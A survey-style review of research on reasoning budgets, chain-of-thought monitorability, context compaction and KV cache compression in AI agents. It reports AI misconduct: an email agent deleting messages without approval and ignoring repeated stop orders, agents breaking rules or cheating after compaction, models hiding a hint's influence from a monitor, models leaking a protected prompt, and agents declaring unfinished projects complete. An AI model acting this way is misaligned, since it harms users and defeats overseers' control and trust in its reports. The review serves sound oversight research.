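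The budget a model needs therefore depends on how long it tends to reason. The larger Qwen3.5-27B reasons at greater length and finished only 0.7% of its responses within 512 tokens. It solved 18.4% of the problems with reasoning on and 95.5% with reasoning off. Harder problems also need larger budgets. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% with reasoning on and 68.4% with it off at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 71.0% with reasoning on and 68.6% with it off.

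The model might have failed only because it had no room left to answer. Nie and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 87.0% with 256 tokens and reasoning mode off, and 56.0% with 512 tokens and reasoning mode on. Reserving half of the 512 tokens for the answer also gave 56.0%, and they conclude that the short reasoning was itself too poor to help. But the runs with and without the reservation match in every reported figure, including average length (460 tokens) and the share of responses that hit the limit (62.6%). Capping the reasoning at 256 tokens should have changed at least one of these figures, so the reservation may not have taken effect.

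Another run in the same experiment is better evidence. The model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning, then received that text with reasoning mode off and had another 256 tokens for its answer. It scored 67.6%, still far below the 87.0% it reached with no earlier reasoning to read. So an unfinished chain of thought can lower accuracy on easy problems. A similar two-step procedure helped on MATH-500, where the researchers used it only when a short direct attempt had run out of tokens. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, accuracy was 74.0%, three percentage points higher than when the reasoning and answer shared a budget of that size.

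### Unfinished reasoning in code and in prose

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested whether limiting tokens degrades some forms of reasoning more than others. They had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 solve mathematics problems with reasoning only in code, only in prose comments, in both, in any form, or with no reasoning at all. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

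DeepSeek-V3.2 again did worse with unfinished reasoning than with none, solving 17% of the problems with ordinary reasoning at half its usual budget and 53% with no reasoning. At the 30% budget, Gemini solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in prose. Mixing code and comments never gave the best result. Results differed as much between models as between formats, and Grok still solved 80% to 90% of the problems at the 30% budget.

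Su and colleagues suggest that half a loop still conveys what the program is meant to do, unlike half a sentence, which may convey nothing. But in the code condition, the answer came from running the program, and an unfinished program usually doesn't run. A simpler explanation is that many of the successes probably came from programs short enough to fit within the limit, since the computer did the arithmetic that prose reasoning has to spell out.

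The reported percentages are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on about 30 problems. The gap between 17% and 53% is hard to attribute to chance, but smaller differences in the study mean little. The researchers also say they haven't tested coding tasks. Reasoning in code about a mathematics problem is quite different from planning changes to a codebase, where running one short program rarely settles the question.

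### Asking for less

A request leaves the model free to finish its thought. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning to a stated number of tokens on GSM8K problems:

| Tokens requested | Tokens used by Qwen3-8B | Correct | Tokens used by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
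| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models went over the smallest budget and stayed well under the largest. Verma concludes that how long a model reasons depends largely on the problem, and that requesting a small budget does not save tokens, nor does requesting a large one improve accuracy.

In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, and it was no less accurate. But 82.5% of the responses exceeded the 256-token target, so a developer who needs a guaranteed maximum needs a hard limit, which greatly reduces accuracy. In another test, the same model got 8.4% of GSM8K problems right with a hard limit of 256 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

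Models reason more than they need to on school problems, which is probably why asking for less reasoning did no harm. A model asked to reason briefly about a change that affects thirty files might leave out something it needs, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### Training a model to be brief

Training can shorten a model's reasoning even when no one asks for brevity or sets a limit at the time of use. Korbak and colleagues, who argued for monitoring chains of thought, worried that such training might also remove the parts that explain a model's behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that penalties on length would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*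 (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined other properties and found that compressing reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts, or less reliable across languages.

The earlier studies of monitoring each tried one kind of penalty. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods, all based on reinforcement learning:

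| Method | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | A right answer within a fixed limit, with no further reward for being shorter |
| L1 | A right answer whose length is close to a target stated in the prompt |
| GLP | A right answer that is shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem |

They applied each method to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings per model and fifteen in all.

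Nobody can directly compare a chain of thought with the whole computation behind an answer, so the researchers measured faithfulness by testing whether the reasoning helps predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model is given a description of a patient and classifies her as not having diabetes. A second model, the predictor, is given the description and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient. It then predicts again with the first model's reasoning included. If the reasoning describes what the answer depended on, the second prediction should be better.

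The score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Before training, predictors guessed Qwen3-8B's answers correctly 68.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 77.8% with it. The improvement of 9.5 points, out of a possible 31.7, gives a score of 29.8%. These figures are averages over three predictors and seven datasets. In six of the datasets, Qwen3-8B had to predict something about a person, such as whether an employee would leave, and in the seventh it had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

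The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and Olmo3-7B by 29% without lowering either score.

### Why the faithfulness score fell

Most of the loss came from the answers becoming less consistent. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by sampling ten answers to each question. They calculated that the lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the eleven settings.

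Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how this happens. Before L1 training, the model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with the middle target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples with diabetic glucose levels, about half with prediabetic levels, and a quarter with normal levels. It still cited glucose in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The score on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

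A drop of this kind shows that the reasoning has become a worse guide to the model's future behaviour. It does not necessarily mean that the reasoning misreports the computation behind an answer. If a model answers yes on one run and no on the next, its reasoning may describe both runs correctly without helping anyone predict a third. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with the next task, but the drop comes more from the variance discussed in the previous section than from concealment.

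Some of the loss did come from the reasoning itself, on the pairs where an explanation matters most, those in which the model gives different answers to two similar cases. On these pairs, even the untrained models' reasoning misled the predictors, lowering their accuracy by 2 to 3 points. For example, a model's reasoning dismissed one patient's genetic risk as unimportant, yet the model changed its answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk. After training for brevity, the reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy on such pairs by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

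### Whether a monitor can still see what influenced the answer

In a variant of the hint test, a monitoring model read only the reasoning and judged whether something added to the prompt had influenced the answer. Its score ranged from 0 to 1.

When the added text revealed the user's opinions, training for brevity lowered scores by at most 0.08, even when the reasoning became up to 70% shorter. The shortened reasoning still tended to begin by summarising the user's beliefs. When the added text was a misleading sentence in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer, most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its smallest target, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

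The misleading sentence's influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the sentence. The monitor classified it as ignored in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often still mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

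The damage tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length, not how long the reasoning was in absolute terms. Olmo3-7B with the smallest L1 target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A developer therefore can't pick one safe length for every model.

None of these tests required a long sequence of actions. The researchers considered a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden tasks during complex work, but in preliminary tests even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete it reliably enough to be evaluated. Whether training for brevity makes a coding agent's written plan less faithful is still unknown.

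### When a model misjudges how much room it has

A model can also stop early while it still has tokens left. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported this in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025). Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its context window but consistently underestimated how much of it was left. When it estimated that little remained, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even if it still had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that doesn't have to imply a feeling.

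Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent it, so the developers had to repeat them at the end. The model also behaved normally when they switched on a version with a window of 1 million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. This supports the explanation, because the model appeared to have much more room while the amount it could use stayed limited. But Cognition gives no figures for how often the problem occurred or how much the larger window reduced it.

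In *Lost in Context* (ICML 2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. They used a judge model to search the reasoning for remarks that the full list of moves would be too long to write out, and compared attempts by the same model at the same number of disks. When the reasoning contained such a remark, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower and correct answers were about 54% longer.

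This fits Lawsen's argument that models in the Tower of Hanoi dispute knew the method but cut their answers short. However, the rate varied widely between models. The researchers attribute 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to giving up this way. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 11%, even though Cognition had complained about that model.

It is less clear that a mistaken belief about the number of tokens available caused the failures. The prompts stated no token limit, and the researchers didn't vary how many tokens appeared to be available. A response that omits the moves fails automatically, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring. Some of the concern about running out of tokens was also justified, because by the paper's figures a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move. The 4,095 moves for twelve disks would therefore take about 102,000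 tokens, well over the 64,000 that the test allowed.

Igbinedion and colleagues also found that models overestimated the length of their answers by 24% when they had expressed the worry and underestimated it by 19% when they hadn't. But they got these estimates by showing the model its finished answer, so they measured how well models judge the length of an existing text, not how well they predict before starting whether it will fit.

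They then trained another model, gpt-oss-20b, on reasoning from correct solutions that contained no such remarks. On new puzzles with seven disks, the share of attempts with a detected remark fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one to two out of 30. With five disks, it rose from 23 to 25. A control model trained on all correct solutions, with or without the remarks, solved 14 of the five-disk puzzles, so filtering the examples mattered. But the small improvement over the original model suggests that giving up was not the main cause of its failures.

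In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents build whole software projects, some agents also stopped early, declaring an incomplete project finished after fewer than 100 turns. The paper attributes this to overconfidence and suggests that models with a thinking mode may convince themselves that their code works without running it. An agent that skips the tests at the end of its plan may therefore be overconfident, or it may think it is running out of room. Giving it more apparent room would help in the second case, but an overconfident agent would need to be made to run the tests.

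### Cheaper reasoning in actual coding work

The mathematics experiments limit the length of a single long answer. A coding agent usually reasons in many short stretches, one before each action, so a limit on each response may hardly affect it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) let Claude Opus 5 use up to 32,000 reasoning tokens per request in some sessions and 4,000 in others. The median turn used 420 tokens under the larger limit and 387 under the smaller one, and the two groups of sessions were indistinguishable overall.

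Many coding tools offer an effort setting, which changes how much work the model does without imposing a fixed limit. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested all five of Opus 5's settings on two sizeable programming jobs. On one job, the core of a business-management system, the model took 9 turns at the lowest setting and 30 at the extra-high setting, and the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.37. A lower setting can therefore also reduce the number of actions, which leaves fewer chances to check the work. The model got full marks at every setting on both jobs, so extra effort could not improve the scores, as the paper points out.

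More reasoning effort can also reduce accuracy. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), coding agents worked on ten long legal tasks. Higher effort settings raised accuracy on average, but the best setting varied by task. On a few tasks, accuracy at the highest setting was less than half its level at medium, because the extra reasoning entrenched a wrong approach.

Some of the best evidence from everyday programming comes from mistakes at Anthropic. Users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced the complaints to three changes. The first, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had given only slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April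 7.

On April 16, Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 and concluded that, in combination with other changes to the prompt, it had hurt coding quality.

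The instruction restricted what the model wrote between actions, where an agent often states its plan or notes what a test result implies. In 25 words, it can say that it will edit line 42, but it has little room to add that the real fault may be in another file. Later steps would then have less information to use, which is a plausible reason for the drop, but Anthropic didn't test it. The company also didn't name the evaluation or say whether agents left more of their plans unfinished. The 3% drop therefore measures the quality of the work, not the faithfulness of what the model wrote.

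The remaining change, on March 26, deleted the model's earlier reasoning without limiting how much new reasoning it could do. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to save time and money. Because of a bug, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

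## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to go through her email and suggest what she might archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

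Yue had used the same request successfully on a small test inbox. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process, but the post doesn't include the summary that would confirm this. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept running commands while she told it to stop three times within three minutes, as her screenshot shows. She sent those orders after the compaction, so it can't have removed them.

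Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and a request much like Yue's. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then wrote a phrase such as "Keep going", and never approved a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 compacted histories once with each of five such phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

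The agent deleted no email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because they are based on only 20 histories. The difference makes Yue's explanation plausible, although the agent usually left the email alone even without the instruction.

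### From a full context to a fresh one

Compaction works much the same way in a coding agent. Suppose the user in the main.py example had added "don't change the tests". When the test output pushes the history past a threshold set below the model's context window, the harness sends the history to the model with a standard request for a summary. It then starts a new context with the system prompt and the summary, and the agent continues from there.

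Agents usually store the full transcript, but Tirmazi and colleagues point out that summarising it from scratch for every request would be slow and expensive. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes, at a cost of $13, to turn an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary. The next compaction therefore starts from the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so details missing from the first summary are also missing from later ones. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

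Many gaps do little harm, because the agent can recover the information from the project:

| What the history contained | Whether the agent can recover it |
|---|---|
| The edit to line 42 | Yes, by reading main.py |
| The failing test | Yes, by running the tests again |
| The remaining steps of the written plan | Only if the agent saved the plan to a file |
| The reason for choosing one repair over another | Only if the agent wrote it down in the project |
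| "Don't change the tests" | No, and the agent has no reason to ask |

### Why long benchmarks barely show the loss

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction lowers scores on long tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on a few tasks from each of three benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to replicate a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, they further train a small language model.

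The researchers first varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, they averaged two compactions or fewer. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed on PaperBench or ProgramBench. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion about any model, and Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to mean much.

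GPT-5.3-Codex did worse even though the harness compacted every model at the same number of tokens. Its runs were also compacted more often than the other models' runs, but GPT-5.4 showed no decline in runs with 16 or more compactions. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models write better summaries, or that models with long context windows had more practice in training at continuing from summaries, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

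They then compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench results:

| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history (the default) | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Default, with older tool output removed along the way | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Default, with the full history saved to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | 0.24 |
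| Earlier reasoning removed before the summary | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the default on any benchmark. Each PaperBench score comes from about six runs, two on each of three papers, so the sizes of the drops are only rough estimates. The drops still suggest that a method that suits one model can harm another.

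Salle and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its work from disk. A score for the finished product therefore does not reflect most of what compaction removes.

### Instructions about how to work

ProgramBench's prompt includes three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had a model judge whether each summary restated each rule, and its judgements agreed well with a person's on 110 summaries. Although the summarising prompt had asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

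Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6. The two GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably account for most of the runs that reached a tenth summary. Some of the rise from one missing rule to two therefore probably comes from the changing mix of models. Even so, rules were lost more slowly than if every summary had dropped each surviving rule with the same probability as the first, which would leave about 2.9 of the three missing by the tenth. A rule that gets into the first summary evidently has a better than average chance of staying.

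The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated in this experiment, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead make an agent less likely to restate it.

Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between people and Claude Code and extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the harness summarised the history. The resulting summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to change. The researchers didn't measure how often the agents went on to break the missing instructions.

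Survival was far lower, 17% on average, when Wang and colleagues inserted test instructions such as "never include my name in your replies" into histories of about 100,000 tokens. Most of their summarising models were small, and they built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, so a model could easily assume that an early instruction belonged to a finished task. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions from real GitHub issues either.

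Later instructions were also more likely to be kept. In one set of agent histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the instructions placed in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. The plans and ground rules an agent is given usually come first, where the model kept the fewest instructions.

### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured whether agents break the rules that compaction removes. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Unrelated work follows, then a request that the agent can't carry out without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models attempted nine such tasks, three times in each condition.

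No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they were given no rule, they did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs. Models never broke the rule when the summary included it, but broke it in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it. These two figures include some runs in which an attacker had tampered with the history, but a second scoring of 81 compaction runs gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%.

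An experiment on GLM-5.1 supports the idea that the missing rule causes the violations. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it had a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, and never once the rule was restored to the same summary.

Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries, and concludes that the failure comes from the model that writes the summary, not the one that acts on it. Violations did stay between 7% and 13% for all three models when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries. But when DeepSeek wrote them, violations ranged from 33% with Claude acting to 93% with DeepSeek acting, so the acting model matters too.

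Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model has no other reason to follow. Violations of ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for bans on actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database.

When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness does not summarise. Violations of the same rule rose after compaction by 50 percentage points when it came from a user message, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

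The 30% figure is a poor estimate of how often deployed agents break rules after compaction. Chen deliberately kept the summaries tight, and the sessions were short and synthetic. The last request also explicitly asks for the forbidden action, so an agent that no longer has the rule is doing as it was told. Yue's agent went further by acting when she had asked only for suggestions.

### Losing the place in a plan

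A summary can preserve the facts and still leave an agent unsure which step it has reached. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps in which an agent can look up almost anything again. At 590 compaction points, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either from the history or from the summary.

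The agent that worked from the summary failed more often on its first action, with about one extra failure in every nine continuations. Over the next few steps, it also repeated more of its earlier calls.

Another test measured how often the agent stopped once its task was finished. With the context limited to 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only the most recent part. Recent raw history apparently shows the state of the work more clearly than an account of the whole task does.

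The limits in these experiments ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, far below those of current coding agents, which can also keep more recent messages intact. The result still matters for measuring plan adherence, because an agent that repeats a finished step after compaction, or continues past the end of its plan, may be trying to follow the plan but be mistaken about which step it has reached.

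### Compressing the model's stored attention data

Compaction shortens the text that a model receives. Developers can also shorten what the model stores about that text. In each layer, a model computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value, and keeps them in memory so that it needn't compute them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query q and uses it to combine the stored values:

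output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V contain the keys and values of the tokens so far, and d is the length of each key. The softmax turns the match between the query and each key into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The cache of keys and values grows with every token, so compression methods delete some entries. A token whose entry is gone gets no weight, so the layer can't use it directly.

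*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of deleting KV cache entries on two small models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The prompts contained instructions that software can check, such as answering in a particular language. As the methods deleted more entries, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others.

In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a task and a rule not to reveal the prompt. When the rule came first, most methods deleted more of the rule's entries than the task's. The models still did the task well but revealed the prompt when asked. When the task came first, performance on the task fell quickly instead. This is partly because some methods favour recent text. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps only the first few tokens and the latest ones.

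Chen and colleagues propose deleting the same share of each instruction:

b₁ / n₁ = b₂ / n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two instructions, and b₁ and b₂ are the numbers that the method keeps. If half the cache must be deleted, a 60-token rule keeps 30 entries and a 200-token task keeps 100. Keeping equal shares raised a combined score for doing the task and protecting the prompt with all five methods. The gain was substantial for StreamingLLM but within the margin of error for several others. Equal shares can't solve the whole problem, because a method may still delete the most important words. K-Norm, one of the five, already deleted fairly evenly from both instructions and still performed badly.

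These experiments compressed fixed prompts in advance, so they don't show how fast an agent would lose instructions as its history grows. If agents do lose instructions this way, the loss would be harder to spot than one caused by a bad summary. A reader can see that a rule is missing from a summary, but after cache compression the rule is still in the transcript, so the agent appears to have ignored it.

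### Rules kept outside the summary

The most direct remedy is to exempt rules from compaction. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context. This resembles the periodic plan reminders that helped coding agents, but Chen's harness repeats the text only when compaction might have removed it.

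A reminder was less effective in the inbox experiment. When the scripted user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The inbox agent had to follow the instruction over many further steps, whereas Chen's tests ended with a single decision. In at least one inbox session, the summary had also misstated the task as deleting promotional email and spam, and restating the instruction doesn't correct that error.

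The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Chen's harness could, because the rule was part of the test. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list included 90% to 95% of their test instructions. They then asked a model to choose between two next actions, only one of which obeyed the instruction. With the list attached, the share of choices that obeyed the instruction rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

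The extractor did worst on limits to an agent's actions, catching 88% of them. It also includes only instructions that would still apply several messages later, when the user asks about something unrelated. "Don't action until I tell you to" belongs to a single task, so it's uncertain whether this method would have saved Yue's email.

### Saving the history and checking the summary

In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the harness saved the full history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. This should in principle make compaction lossless, yet scores didn't improve, and those of GPT-5.3-Codex fell. To benefit from the file, an agent has to suspect that something is missing and then find it in a very long record. It may well do so when it needs a forgotten test result for the next step, but it can carry on working without a forgotten prohibition, so nothing prompts it to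 look.

The harness can also check the summary before the agent relies on it. Of the 13 open-source coding agents that Rombaut examined, only Gemini CLI does this. After each summary, it calls the model again to check whether any critical information is missing. The source code can't show how often this check finds a problem.

Min and colleagues judge a summary by what the agent does next. Their method, TRACE, lets the agent continue several times from the same point, with the history and with the summary, and counts the next few actions that fail or repeat an earlier call:

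extra burden = average count with the summary − average count with the history

TRACE uses this measure to choose between summaries, and a language model revises the summarising prompt based on those choices. On AppWorld, the resulting prompt outperformed other compression methods. Min and colleagues developed the prompt with MiniMax-M3, but it also worked for Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more tasks with the compressed context than with its full history.

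The comparison needs a copy of the environment in which the agent can try each continuation, so it is better suited to developing a prompt than to live work. It also misses the failure in Yue's inbox, because deleting an email the user wanted to keep is neither a failed action nor a repeated one. A summary that led to that deletion could therefore get a perfect score.

### Training an agent to compact

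A fixed threshold can trigger compaction in the middle of an investigation, when the agent still needs the details. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model to choose when to compact. The model compacts when it completes a stage of the work, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the repair. It therefore doesn't have to estimate how much room is left, an estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often got wrong.

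The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, almost never compacted its history voluntarily, even when its prompt explained how. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model watch it work and correct when it compacted, what it put in the summary, and what it did immediately afterwards. The harness carried out the corrected actions, and each run continued from there. They trained the model on 1,052 of these runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a final patch that passed the tests.

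| Version of the model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with its full history | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| After training on corrected runs | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 39.6% | 24.5% |

All three versions had a window of 256,000 tokens, which no run on SWE-bench filled. The trained model may have done better because it had become a better programmer, regardless of compaction. To check, Zhang and colleagues reran the final version with a harness that ignored its requests to compact. Working compaction raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points when each task had a budget of $0.10, but the difference was only 1.9 points when the budget was $4.00. Compaction therefore helped mainly by making the work cheaper, and most of the improvement at the larger budget came from the training itself.

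Reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the summaries. The share that omitted important facts about the task or the code fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. These figures come from a keyword search with some manual checks, so they don't show whether the next steps made sense. In one run before reinforcement learning, the summary recorded an unresolved syntax error but gave finishing as the next step, and the patch failed because of that error.

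AutoCompact leaves the original task in the context unchanged, so it protects any rules the user states at the start. A later instruction, such as "ask me before you change the database", has no such protection. A patch can pass every test whether or not the agent asked, so the reward gives the model no reason to keep that instruction in its summary.

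## Training models to act on their plans

Reminders, enforced steps and protected instructions leave the model unchanged. Training could instead make a model more likely to follow the plans it writes, but most training of coding agents doesn't aim at this. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), reinforcement learning for long coding tasks typically gives the whole trajectory one reward, based on running the final patch.

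### What a reward for the result teaches

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the attempts are compared with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the usual version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

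Suppose an agent tries to fix the main.py bug eight times, in the version where a function in another file has started returning numbers, and two attempts pass the tests. With rewards of 1 and 0, the passing attempts get an advantage of 1.62 and the failing ones −0.54. In one failing attempt, the agent writes that it will repair the function but edits line 42 instead. Training makes both the correct plan and the wrong edit less likely. In one passing attempt, the agent writes that it will convert the number at line 42 but repairs the function instead. Training then makes both the wrong plan and the correct repair more likely.

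These errors partly cancel out over many attempts if correct plans lead to success more often than wrong ones. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains a web agent to follow a plan by rewarding only an exactly correct final answer, which relies on this kind of indirect effect. But an agent that succeeds while ignoring its plan gets the same reward as one that succeeds by following it.

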